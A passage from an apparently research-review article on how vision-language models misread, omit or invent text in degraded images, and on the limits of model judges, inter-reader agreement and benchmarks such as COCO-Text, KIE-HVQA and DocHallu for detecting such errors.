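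Vohra and Xu believe that the format explains much of the difference between Gemini's behaviour here and its behaviour on the codes. A code has to be exactly right, and nothing in the prompt suggests what it might be, while a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible guess. They did not test this, for example by offering a choice of codes in the eye exam. The format also can't explain why Claude and Gemini differ, because both saw the same options. If Vohra and Xu are right, the reassuring result on random codes may not carry over to prescriptions, because a drug that comes in four strengths gives a model something close to a multiple-choice question, even if nobody lists the options.

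Some of these apparent losses are due to chance. On 8 to 37 questions, each model went the other way, answering correctly with the whole photograph and wrongly with the tiles. The gains in accuracy imply roughly 75 to 125 apparent losses for each Claude or Gemini model. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, they account for 8 to 36 per cent of those losses. Vohra and Xu also collected only one answer per question and ran every model at a low reasoning level, so the exact percentages could change with other settings. Little can be learned about the OpenAI models' perception from this comparison, because the service had rejected most of the photographs in question.

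### Detail that arrives but goes unread

A model can miss a detail because the service discarded the pixels that showed it, or because the model received those pixels and failed to use them. Claude received 304 of the 601 photographs at full size, and even on those, the tiles raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated the two causes in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 2,753 wrong answers that became right when the model also received a full-resolution crop of the relevant region. For those where the service-style shrinking had removed pixels, they then looked for the cheapest change that worked equally well. They tried four, in this order:

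1. giving the model the visual tokens it had already computed for the region;
2. removing the surroundings, or encoding the region again at the same size;
3. enlarging the pixels that the model had already received;
4. supplying new pixels from the original image.

A change counted only if it worked on the relevant region and failed on a random region of the same size. This control rules out cases where the model would have changed its answer after any second look.

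When the first image had one-seventeenth of the original's pixels (about a quarter of its width and height), enlarging the pixels the model had already received corrected 47 to 73 per cent of the errors, whereas enlarging a random region corrected 1 to 3 per cent. Depending on the benchmark, 23 to 50 per cent of the errors required new pixels. That share fell to 12 to 23 per cent when the first image kept a quarter of the pixels. For questions about text, the benefit levelled off once the region was enlarged to four times its received width and height, and enlarging it further made reading worse.

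Enlarging an image adds no information, but it spreads the same marks over more visual tokens, which seems to let the model extract stronger evidence from them. If enlarging a crop changes the model's answer from "10 mg" to "70 mg", the 7 was already in the original input. The model may still have arrived at "10 mg" either by mistaking the 7 for a 1 or by filling in the usual dose. Ge and colleagues used known locations for the relevant regions and studied only errors that a crop could fix, so their percentages exclude cases where the model used the wrong part of the image or could not read the detail at any size.

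### Text that people read and models do not

Models can also fail to read large, sharp text if its shapes are unusual. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined parts of different characters. They also split 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", into halves and printed one half in red over the other in green. Ten human readers scored 100 per cent. No model got more than 5.2 per cent of the idioms exactly right or more than 20 per cent of the English words.

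The main control was the wording of the prompt, which either only asked for the text, explained that the characters were composites, or revealed that the answer was an idiom. If the models had misunderstood the task, the explanations should have helped a lot, but they helped only slightly. When Claude Opus 4.1 was told that the answer was an idiom, the average similarity between its answers and the correct ones fell from 15.5 to 1.8 per cent. Perhaps it then named real idioms that shared few characters with the right ones, which would be invention, but the scores don't show what it wrote.

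Zhang and colleagues describe the models as near-perfect on clean text but give no scores for clean versions of the same idioms and words. Without those scores, readers can't calculate how much of the failure the cutting and overlaying caused. The longer English prompt also described the halves as "diagonally fused", which doesn't match the red and green overlay. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also fail on similar material.

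*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) has a better control, because it also tests the same models on smaller copies of the same images. In each of the 300 images, thin outlines spell one phrase and soft shading spells another in the same place. Ten people, each reading part of the set, got both phrases right in 96 per cent of the images. Six models read the outlined phrase in 80 to 100 per cent of the images but the shaded one in at most 1 per cent. Shrinking the images from 512 to 64 pixels a side erased the outlines, and the models then read 94 to 100 per cent of the shaded phrases. The models could recognise the shaded letters, so the sharp outlines must have interfered in the larger images.

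İncidelen and colleagues also told the models that each image contained two texts, but instructed them not to guess and to return only one text if they could read only one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's average rose from 1.09 texts per image to 1.99, although models still read almost none of the shaded phrases in full. Most of the models' second texts had nothing to do with the shaded phrase. In some, a few letters matched the shading and the model had filled in the rest, mixing perception with invention. Telling the models to expect two texts seems to have led them to invent text they would not otherwise have written. The two Claude models were much less affected and returned barely more than one text per image.

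Content moderators encounter the same kind of text. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, built SquintBench from 1,076 images, mostly profile pictures, that had passed through a working content-moderation system. The images hide web addresses, contact details or slogans in their broad light and dark areas, and a viewer can read this text by squinting. Six people transcribed all the images and scored 98.6 out of 100 on ANLS, a similarity measure for text answers. Four large models scored between 8.3 and 24.4.

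For three of these models, Peng and colleagues counted the different kinds of complete failure on the original images.

| Model | Complete failures | Wrong text | States that it cannot read or view the image | Empty answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 947 | 365 | 561 | 19 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 744 | 307 | 0 | 437 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 816 | 371 | 0 | 445 | 0 |

These answers all score zero, although their consequences differ. A moderator who gets "cannot read" knows to look at the picture. An empty answer could mean that the model cannot read the text or, falsely, that the picture has none. In the examples Peng and colleagues print, all three models replied that there was no text in the image.

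Shrinking the pictures to 40 by 40 pixels changed both the number and the mix of errors. Gemini's complete failures fell to 350 and its empty answers almost disappeared, but it still gave wrong text for 329 pictures. Claude's failures rose to 881, and its wrong texts roughly doubled to 607. With the text a little easier to detect, Claude attempted more transcriptions and got most of the additional ones wrong.

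These comparisons need a human score. Peng and colleagues had two people try to read the images in HC-Bench, another collection of hidden text, and on average the two recovered the text in only 35.7 per cent of the images. A model that fails on HC-Bench may be failing on text that most people can't read either.

### Where in the model reading fails

To trace the failure inside a model, Peng and colleagues made SquintCtrl, a set of synthetic images with text at known positions. They used an image generator to create ordinary scenes around a black-and-white pattern of letters. One part of the set has 500 pairs of images, one with text and one without, made by the same process. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the signals inside the vision encoder of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that scores 26.5 on SquintBench, without changing the model.

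Each probe's score is the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random image with the feature above a random image without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 for detecting whether an image contained hidden text. For identifying which characters it contained, the AUC peaked at 0.72 in Chinese and 0.61 in Latin script. The encoder's signals therefore indicate the presence of text much more clearly than its content.

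This weakness arises partly because the model has to locate the information about the letters among many irrelevant patches. A probe given only the patches that carried the characters reached 0.77, compared with 0.65 when the researchers moved the same selection of patches elsewhere in the image, so the character patches do contain some information about the letters.

Fine texture also makes text harder to read. Blurring the SquintBench images, without changing the number of visual tokens, raised Qwen's score from 26.4 to 39.3. With the number of tokens fixed at 64, stronger blurring raised it from 29.2 to 67.0. Increasing the contrast did not help. In the eye exam, by contrast, any loss of fine detail makes small letters harder to read. Blur can make text easier or harder to read, depending on whether the letters are coarser or finer than the texture around them.

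Retraining provides further evidence that the problem is mainly visual. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen to read hidden text and varied which parts of the model could change. Qwen scored 29.3 when only the language model was trainable, 71.1 when only the vision encoder was, and 88.6 when both were. However, the retrained model did not do significantly better than the original on SquintCtrl scenes with the faintest letters, because their strokes had mostly disappeared from the image and training could not recover them.

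A visual failure can still lead to invented text. At 120 character positions, Peng and colleagues gave each model the correct text up to that point and examined the wrong next characters to which it assigned the highest probabilities. In the original Qwen model, these probabilities had a correlation of 0.56 with those it assigned without an image, but only 0.13 with the characters' visual similarity to the correct one. Its wrong candidates matched linguistic expectation far more closely than shape. After retraining, the correlation with visual similarity rose to 0.29, while the correlation with the text-only probabilities barely changed, at 0.54. Overlap between printed characters is a crude measure of visual similarity. All the internal tests also used one small model, so the figures may not apply to the larger models that fail on SquintBench.

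### Errors that a judge attributes to perception

Probes and altered images take a lot of work, and commercial models can't be probed. An easier method is to use another model to classify each error by its cause. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* for 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, and attributed 73 per cent of the wrong answers to visual perception.

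Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models, assigned the labels. For each question a model got wrong, Claude was given one of that model's wrong answers, the reference answer and any image, and it labelled the main cause. Kelly and colleagues applied that label to the model's other wrong answers to the same question, so 1,492 labels cover 5,552 wrong answers. They checked some labels by hand but did not have human annotators validate them. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause 84 per cent of the time and put the overall share of perception errors at 72 per cent.

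Most of those perception errors have little to do with reading text. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 per cent. All other perception errors, including misread text, make up about 19 per cent. Only 11 of the benchmark's 136 groups of questions test text and symbol recognition. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that earlier models had failed, so the 73 per cent is not an estimate of the share of perception errors in everyday use.

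The agreement between judges shows that another model would label most errors the same way, but not that the labels are correct. Both judges saw only the wrong answer and the question materials, so they had to infer how the model reached that answer. If both tend to blame perception for any wrong answer about an image, they will agree even when the answer was a guess. They may also miss the same details as the models they judge.

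Kelly and colleagues have some independent evidence that perception limits the scores. They measured how often models answered all four versions of a question correctly four times in a row, at low and high reasoning effort. Higher effort raised this rate by an average of 29.7 percentage points for logical deduction, but by only 5.7 points for text and symbol recognition. We would expect this if the models lacked visual detail, since reasoning can't restore a digit that the encoder failed to capture. The result doesn't show whether the models then chose a look-alike or made up a likely answer.

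## Images that neither people nor models can verify

Claude Fable 5.2 had a reference answer for every question when it classified the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, but a patient who photographs a smudged prescription has no reference answer. If a model reads the dose as "10 mg" and the patient asks a friend or a second model to check that against the photograph, the checker cannot see the missing digit either.

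This limit has an exact form. Suppose the digit is so blurred that the image fits both possible doses equally well:

P(image | 10 mg) = P(image | 70 mg)

A judge that has only this image and the model's answer will then approve "10 mg" just as often when the doctor wrote 70 as when the doctor wrote 10. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that nothing a person or a model works out from an image alone can contain more information about the original text than the image does. Any view the judge still has about the answer can come only from its language prior.

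The judge may still be able to spot a grounding error without knowing the true dose. To do so, the judge has to recognise that the digit is unrecoverable instead of filling it in, and both people and models find that hard.

### How people decide that text is illegible

Veit, Matera and colleagues (2016) labelled 173,589 text regions in 63,686 everyday photographs for *COCO-Text*. The photographs came from an object-recognition collection, so nobody had chosen them for readable text. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked the legible regions from grids of cropped images. Regions they didn't pick were shown again, for up to three rounds in total, and a region picked in any round went on to transcription.

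A worker who couldn't read a region at that stage could still flag it as illegible. If the worker transcribed it, other workers decided by majority vote whether the transcription was correct. If no transcription passed after three rounds, the region was labeled "illegible". The label therefore covers both text that nobody could read and text on which the workers couldn't agree. In the first round, the workers only checked transcriptions from OCR programs, so they were like a judge who sees a model's answer before forming their own reading.

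To test the labels, Veit and colleagues carefully annotated 1,000 random images themselves. The crowd had found 57 per cent of the text regions that these experts found, including 84 per cent of the legible ones but only 39 per cent of the illegible ones. About 60 per cent of the text in the sample must therefore have been illegible. For the regions the crowd had found, the crowd's legibility labels matched the experts' 87 per cent of the time. On borderline text, the crowd leaned towards "illegible" and the experts slightly towards "legible".

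Veit and colleagues describe the 87 per cent figure as accuracy, which assumes that the experts were right. But the experts saw only the same photographs, and nobody went back to the street to read the signs. The experts may have called more borderline text legible because they looked harder or because they were more willing to guess, and we can't tell which from the photographs.

The Robust Reading Competition, a series of contests for text-reading systems that began in 2003, does not score unreadable text. *The Robust Reading Competition Annotation and Evaluation Platform* (Karatzas, Gómez and colleagues, 2017) describes a "do not care" label for text that the scoring program should ignore. Annotators can apply it to words that are partly cut off, too low in resolution, in a script outside the contest, or unreadable for any other reason.

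Annotators sometimes treated similar text differently, partly because they could easily guess an unreadable word when the words on either side were readable. They then had trouble deciding whether to mark the word "do not care". In one image, they could guess "food" from the scene and "are" from the neighbouring words.

The organisers responded with two checks. Annotators first viewed the words of each image out of context and moved them between "care" and "do not care". Later, they viewed words from the whole dataset one at a time, in random order. The words "food" and "are" were unreadable when shown alone.

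According to Karatzas and colleagues, the one-at-a-time check eliminates the bias from context, though they give no figures. The check can't remove expectations about the word itself. Someone who sees an "f", a smudge and a "d" may still think of "food" without seeing the neighbouring words.

### What unscored regions hide

Ignoring unreadable regions makes sense if the aim is to compare how well systems read, because the organisers have no trustworthy text to score against. But models are also most likely to invent text in these regions.

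Suppose an image has 80 readable words and 20 words in "do not care" regions. One model reads 76 of the readable words correctly, gets four wrong and leaves the other 20 blank. A second model does equally well on the readable words but makes up a word for each of the 20. Both score 95 per cent, although a fifth of the second model's output is made up.

The benchmark could count any word a model reports in those regions as an error. This would separate the two models only if the labels are reliable. A model that correctly read a borderline word would lose points if the annotators had marked it illegible, and the disagreements over COCO-Text suggest that this would not be rare.

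Researchers who want to study the unscored regions may have trouble finding them. COCO-Text records where its illegible regions are, although Veit and colleagues score recognition only on legible English text. *TextOCR* (Singh, Pang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single full stop as the label for both illegible words and words in non-Latin scripts. Of its 1,320,064 labelled words, 416,995 have no transcription. A sharp Chinese sign and an unreadable smudge have the same label, so a researcher would have to check the images to tell them apart.

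Some newer benchmarks leave such decisions to models. KIE-HVQA, which He and colleagues built, uses models to check visibility, and *DatBench* (2026) uses a model to remove questions it flags as ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution.

### Model judges on readable images

A model that can't judge answers about readable images is unlikely to do better on unreadable ones. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four model judges by planting errors in answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote good answers to questions about 600 images from seven existing benchmarks, then rewrote them with specific errors, such as "a blue car" for a red one or "12%" for "15%". Human reviewers kept 1,253 rewritten answers that deserved a lower score than the original and 473 rewordings that deserved the same score.

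The judges scored one answer at a time, chose the better of two, or scored an answer against a correct reference. In some versions they also had a list of criteria, such as whether visible evidence supported the answer. The table shows how often they missed the planted errors.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no criteria | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
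| One answer, with criteria | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Two answers, with criteria | 11.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| One answer and a reference | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |

The definition of a missed error differs slightly by method. When scoring one answer, the judge missed an error if it gave the flawed answer the same score as the original. When choosing between two answers, it missed the error if it did not pick the original. When given a reference, it missed the error if it gave the flawed answer full marks.

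These miss rates probably understate how often the judges missed errors. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored single answers without criteria, its score changed for 58 per cent of the planted errors and 57 per cent of the harmless rewordings. GPT-5.4, with criteria and a scoring guide for each, changed its score for 74 per cent of the errors and 74 per cent of the rewordings. If a judge's score changes just as often when nothing is wrong, a change is weak evidence that the judge noticed an error. These rates include changes in either direction, so the judges may still have lowered their scores more often for real errors.

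Comparing two answers has the same weakness. The judges treated a harmless rewording as making a difference in 78 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest miss rate in these comparisons, but it had written the original answers and the planted errors, so it may have preferred its own original wording.

Khan and colleagues don't report a separate miss rate for misread text in these answers, because **such errors** fall into several of their categories, including one for misread charts and labels and one in which a STOP sign becomes a GO sign. The closest result comes from the other half of their study, where the judges assessed pictures made by an image generator, with planted errors such as "COEFEE" for "COFFEE" on a shop sign and "STO" for "STOP". Text errors were surprisingly hard for the judges to detect when they had a correct picture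 for comparison.

However, only 162 of the 332 pictures in that category have wrong or missing text or symbols. The others have swapped labels or symbols, or correct text with something wrong in the background, such as a sign floating in the air. The result therefore suggests that judges overlook misspellings in pictures, but it doesn't measure how often.

More reasoning helped the judges score single answers about images, but it generally made their comparisons worse. Khan and colleagues did not degrade any of the images, so in most cases the judges had the evidence they needed and still missed the error.

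### Judges that repair what they read

A judge might miss "COEFEE" because it reads the sign as "COFFEE". *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Image generators often draw letters with missing or extra strokes. To correct this, developers commonly have another model transcribe the picture, then reward the generator if the transcription has a small edit distance from the requested text. If the transcribing model reads a malformed letter as the correct one, the generator is rewarded for badly drawn text.

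Zhu and colleagues asked models to transcribe generated pictures and mark every malformed character. They counted a picture as a success only if the model marked between 0.7 and 1.43 times as many characters as human annotators had. The table gives the results for whole pictures with English text. Recall is the share of flawed pictures that a model detected by this standard, and precision is the share of its detections that were right.

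| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 18% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, reasoning mode | 18% | 26% |
| InternVL3-8B | 17% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% | 29% |
| PP-OCRv5 | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B after training | 96% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 97% | 78% |

The models failed either by using their language priors to turn a malformed word into a proper one or by omitting badly blurred and distorted text. PP-OCRv5, a conventional recogniser, probably scored zero because it outputs characters and has no obvious way to mark one as damaged.

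The last two rows show that the missing strokes were detectable. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures in which annotators had marked the flawed characters, and on synthetic pictures in which a program had deleted, swapped or added strokes. The model went from detecting almost no flawed pictures to detecting nearly all of them. A judge can therefore learn to notice when the marks don't properly support a reading, even though it can't learn what unrecoverable text said. The test pictures came from the same sources as the training pictures, so the skill may not carry over to camera blur or coffee stains.

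*Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) calls these repairs "forced normalization." The model replaces malformed characters with the nearest familiar ones, which erases the errors it was supposed to report. Some models in that study made the opposite mistake and marked difficult but correct handwriting as wrong.

A judge can also be too strict with correctly rendered text. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,500 written questions into images and gave Qwen3-VL-32B each image with its original text to check that the two matched. The scale was 2 for a flawless image, 1 for small defects and 0 for clear errors. On 200 examples that people had also labelled, the model gave the right score 75 per cent of the time, and most of its wrong scores were too low.

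Liu and colleagues show flawless images that the judge marked down, and suggest that small print or dense layouts caused the errors. More than a third of the benchmark's images use 9-point type, in which a capital letter is about 6 pixels tall. That is close to the smallest text that models could read in the eye exam. The judge was given the correct text, but it still had to read the image to check that the two matched. Liu and colleagues therefore had people recheck every image that scored below 2.

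*Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) relies on a prompt to stop its judge from repairing text. The prompt forbids inferring missing text or correcting errors, and requires the lower score in case of doubt. This may make the judge stricter, but it adds no evidence about the image. The prompt may also fail when a model reads "COEFEE" as "COFFEE" without detecting the error.

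### Agreement between readers who can't see the text

Two readers can agree on text that neither can read, though researchers often treat agreement as a sign that a reading is right. Suppose a dose is totally blurred and could be 10 mg or 70 mg. Both readers know that 10 mg is the usual dose, and each independently answers "10 mg" 90 per cent of the time, so they usually agree.

both answer 10 mg: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

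both answer 70 mg: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The two readers agree 82 per cent of the time with no evidence from the image. If one is the model under test and the other is a judge who approves any answer matching its own, the judge approves 82 per cent of the model's guesses.

The readers' agreement is most misleading when the text is unusual. If the doctor wrote 70 mg, the readers still agree 82 per cent of the time, but 81 of every 82 agreements are on the wrong dose. If nine in ten prescriptions are for 10 mg, the agreed answers are right 89 per cent of the time across all prescriptions, compared with 90 per cent for always answering "10 mg" without looking.

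Two readers who can see the digit, but who each independently misread it as the other digit 10 per cent of the time, also agree 82 per cent of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether the readers relied on the image or on a shared prior.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

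The agreement expected by chance is calculated from how often each reader gives each answer overall. In the example it is also 82 per cent, so kappa is zero, which correctly shows that the readers share no evidence about individual prescriptions. But the correction stops working if the usual dose varies. Suppose the usual dose is 10 mg for half of the prescriptions and 70 mg for the other half, and both readers can tell which dose is usual from the name of the drug. Each reader then gives each answer half the time, so the agreement expected by chance falls to 50 per cent while the observed agreement stays at 82 per cent.

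kappa = (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64

Many researchers would call 0.64 substantial agreement, yet neither reader has seen a single digit.

Readers who cannot see the text agree more often when their prior strongly favours one answer. If two such readers share a prior and each independently picks an answer with the probability that prior gives it, the probability that they agree is the sum of the candidates' squared probabilities.

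| What both readers expect | Agreement with no visual evidence |
|---|---|
| Two doses, 90% and 10% | 82% |
| Two doses, equally likely | 50% |
| Four doses, 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% | 52% |
| 100 surnames, equally likely | 1% |

This may be why different models wrote different words for the unrecoverable patch in the Berrutti Archive, where no single word was clearly the most likely. Their disagreement was a useful warning. But on a form with a few common answers, several models could make up the same one. If the same answer were the most likely for every model, models that always pick their most likely candidate, as many do at their most predictable settings, would agree every time.

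### More judges, better judges and closer looks

When the text is unreadable, adding judges only makes a panel more likely to choose the common answer. If three judges each favour "10 mg" 90 per cent of the time under total blur, the majority favours it 97 per cent of the time. With five judges, the figure is 99 per cent. The same arithmetic makes a panel more accurate than its members when they can see the text and make independent mistakes.

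A second model can still be useful on readable pages, especially if it transcribes them itself. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to find bad transcriptions among 1,000 PDF pages that people had scored. In the first, a model looked at the page and judged the quality of the transcription. In the second, the same model made its own transcription of the page, and a program measured how much the two transcriptions differed.

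The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. Judging scored 36.1 to 40.0 and comparing transcriptions scored 48.0 to 51.3, depending on the model. For the worst pages, comparing scored 65 to 70 and judging only 48 to 55. Judging was better at recognising nearly perfect pages with two of the three models. Perhaps a model shown a fluent but wrong transcription tends to accept it rather than check it, which would explain why a separate reading catches more of the bad pages.

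The method assumes that correct readings tend to agree and wrong ones tend to differ. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in the answers of 210 models on OCRBench, where most text is readable enough to have one clear answer. The assumption fails for the two readers of the blurred dose, because their wrong readings also agree.

Close agreement between judges can also mean that they all apply a clear rule in the same way. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026), a benchmark that plants traps in OCR tasks, reports high agreement among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 450 responses. In a separate check, PhD students rated 286 responses without seeing GPT-4o's labels. This check provides evidence that agreement among the three models can't, because the students are less likely to make the same mistakes as a model. On trap questions, the students and GPT-4o could also compare a model's explanation with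 a record of the actual trap, rather than relying on what seemed plausible.

A stronger judge adds information only if the image still contains something that the weaker judge missed. Some models can read smaller letters than others, and the trained versions of Qwen and InternVL found flaws that the originals missed. A judge with better vision could therefore catch a misread 7 that is faint but visible. It has no advantage when the text is unrecoverable, and if its better knowledge of language gives it firmer expectations, it will agree with other strong models more often. Two judges that cannot see the dose but each independently guess the usual one 99 per cent of the time will agree in 98 per cent of cases. Khan and colleagues also found that a high position on general leaderboards did not reliably predict judging skill.

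An enlarged crop adds information only if it comes from an original file with more detail than the judge first received. Enlarging the same pixels can make them easier to read, as it did for the models that Ge and colleagues tested, but it can't restore a digit that the camera never captured. Software that sharpens a smudge by drawing likely strokes is worse, because the judge may mistake those strokes for evidence.

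### When a reference transcription helps

A reference transcription can supply information missing from a degraded image if it comes from another source, such as a pharmacy's record or the file the page was printed from. If an annotator transcribed the same degraded image, as with most COCO-Text transcriptions, the reference is just another reading of it. That matters little for clear text, but on borderline words a model can lose points for disagreeing with an annotator's guess.

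A judge with poor vision can still be reliable if it has an independent record to check answers against. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of screenshots of web pages. In 3,900 pairs, a program had changed one visual property of one element, such as the thickness of its text, and recorded the change. The best model found only 40.7 per cent of the changes. Three judges compared the models' answers with the record. Their average kappa was 0.93, and they ranked all 13 models in the same order.

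Two of those judges, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-VL-397B, found 36.4 and 30.1 per cent of the changes when they were tested. They could still judge answers about changes they had missed, because they only had to compare a written answer with a written record. The judge in *VISTA-Bench* also had a reference, but had to compare it with tiny letters in an image, and got a quarter of the scores wrong.

Even an independent record of the dose shows only whether the model's answer is correct. If the model guesses "10 mg" and happens to be right, the benchmark can count that as a grounding error only if it also has a label marking the digit as unreadable. That label has to come from someone who looked at the degraded image without knowing the dose.

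## Keeping a known original behind the degraded image

A judge can get an independent record of the text by starting from a clear image. For example, a researcher could take a sharp photograph of a prescription, write down the dose, and then blur the first digit or take a second photograph from across the room. The model is given only the degraded image, and the judge compares its answer with the dose from the clear one.

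The benchmark still needs a separate label for whether the text can be recovered from the degraded image. If the original prescription reads "70 mg", how to interpret a model's answer depends on whether the digit is still legible.

| Answer | Digit partly legible | Digit unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 70 mg | Probably a correct reading | Lucky guess |
| 10 mg | Misreading, invention or a mixture | Invention |
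| Cannot read | Missed a readable digit | Correct abstention |

A benchmark that has only the original text can't tell the two columns apart.

### A visibility label for every character

For their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, He and colleagues tried to record each character of the original text and how visible it was. The 400 test items and 2,000 training items ask for specific fields on documents such as receipts, invoices and identity cards. The test images come from 100 OCRBench questions, the WildReceipt collection of receipts, and 200 templates of cards and other documents made with GPT-4o's image generator. The researchers added fictional details to the templates in Photoshop.

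They prepared the OCRBench images in four steps, and treated the receipts in much the same way:

1. A text detector and a character-locating model found the position of each character in the answer.
2. GPT-4o put the characters in reading order, because the locating model could return them in any order.
3. A program damaged some of those positions at random.
4. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each looked at a crop of every damaged character and voted "visible" or "invisible". According to the conference version of the paper, a human expert settled any disagreement.

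Each character then belongs to one of three classes: clear, partly hidden but still recognisable to a person, or lost. A model should copy clear characters, transcribe partly hidden ones but flag them as damaged, and leave a space for lost ones. In the word "Beautiful", for example, suppose the "e" is partly hidden, the "t" and "i" are completely covered, and the other six letters are clear. The right output is "Beau", a gap and "ful", with a flag on the "e". The model has to leave the gap even though almost any reader of English could complete the word.

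Flagging a damaged digit matters even when it doesn't change the text. GPT-4o answered "224mg" when asked for the sodium content on a food label with a partly covered digit. The model that He and colleagues trained gave the same three digits but flagged the covered one, and they count GPT-4o's answer as a failure to notice damage. On another label, the second digit of the carbohydrate content was completely covered, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model invented a 4, giving "54.1g".

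Voting on single-character crops avoids the problem that annotators for the Robust Reading Competition had with "food" and "are", since a crop of the covered "t" doesn't show the rest of the word. But a person checks a crop only when the two voting models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, disagree. If neither can read a faint letter that people could, the benchmark labels it as lost, and a better model that reads it correctly loses marks. Both voting models are also tested on the benchmark, so the labels partly depend on what two of the tested models can read.

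The benchmark scores similarity out of 100 for clear characters, unclear characters and the complete answer, then averages the three. The table shows 2025 results, all for models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Complete answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
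| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.64 | 32.81 | 16.95 | 22.14 |
| Trained 7B model, supervised stage only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained 7B model, with reinforcement learning | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The score for unclear characters combines two skills, reading partly hidden characters and leaving lost ones blank. A model that misreads every partly hidden letter and a model that fills every gap could get similar scores, even though He and colleagues had labels that would distinguish them. Filling a gap may also barely lower the score for the complete answer. If "Beautiful" has two lost letters and the reference has a space for each, a model that writes the full word is two edits away out of nine characters and still gets a similarity of 0.78.

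The clear-character scores are strangely low. GPT-4o answered 163 of OCRBench's 200 key-information questions correctly, yet it scored 24.41 for undamaged characters on the KIE-HVQA questions taken from OCRBench. Damage to neighbouring letters is unlikely to have such a large effect. The untrained models may instead have lost marks because they didn't label characters in the format the scoring program expected, which the 7B model had been trained to use. If so, the 28-point gap between the 7B model and GPT-4o overstates the difference in how often they hallucinate.

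The published results also contain apparent copying errors. The rows for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a Qwen2.5-VL "8B" are identical in all 16 columns, and InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-78B have identical scores on the generated cards. The trained model started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so if the "8B" row is a mislabelled 7B row with the wrong numbers, readers can't calculate how much the training helped.

Some of the gain may also come from familiar material, because the training data included WildReceipt. The trained model beat GPT-4o by 31 points on receipts and 34 on the OCRBench questions, but by only 14.5 on the generated cards, which were not in the training data. The ablation tests by He and colleagues are better evidence that the method works, because they change only the reward. The model scored 44.15 on unclear characters when they rewarded only clear ones, and 61.34 when they rewarded all three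 parts.

### Copying signals from the clear image

Hwang and colleagues also pair each damaged image with its original. Their benchmark, DocHallu, has 2,671 such pairs across three document tasks. Every model they tested presented missing or damaged content as if it were visible, and did so more often for numbers than for words.

One likely reason is that the surviving letters of a word often leave only one or two possibilities, while almost any digit can fill a gap in a number. The scoring rule also matters, because a benchmark that counted only wrong answers would show more hallucination on numbers even if a model filled in words and numbers equally often, since more of the guessed numbers would be wrong.

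Paired images also let researchers look for the source of an error inside the model, using activation patching. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to questions about objects, describes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model answers from the intact image, and the researchers save its internal signals.
2. In the corrupted run, it answers from damaged visual input. That study added enough random noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.
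3. In the patched run, the model gets the damaged input again, but the researchers replace the signals of one component with those saved from the clean run.

In each run, Δ measures the model's preference for the correct token over an incorrect one. It is the difference between the two tokens' scores, which equals the log-odds of the correct token against the incorrect one.

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted)

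total effect = Δ(clean) − Δ(corrupted)

Suppose the log-odds of 70 mg against 10 mg are 4 when the prescription is clear and −2 when it is blurred, so the total effect is 6. If the researchers blur the digit but copy in the clean signals from one layer of the vision encoder, and the log-odds rise from −2 to 2.5, the indirect effect is 4.5. That layer's signals were enough to restore three-quarters of the lost preference for 70 mg.

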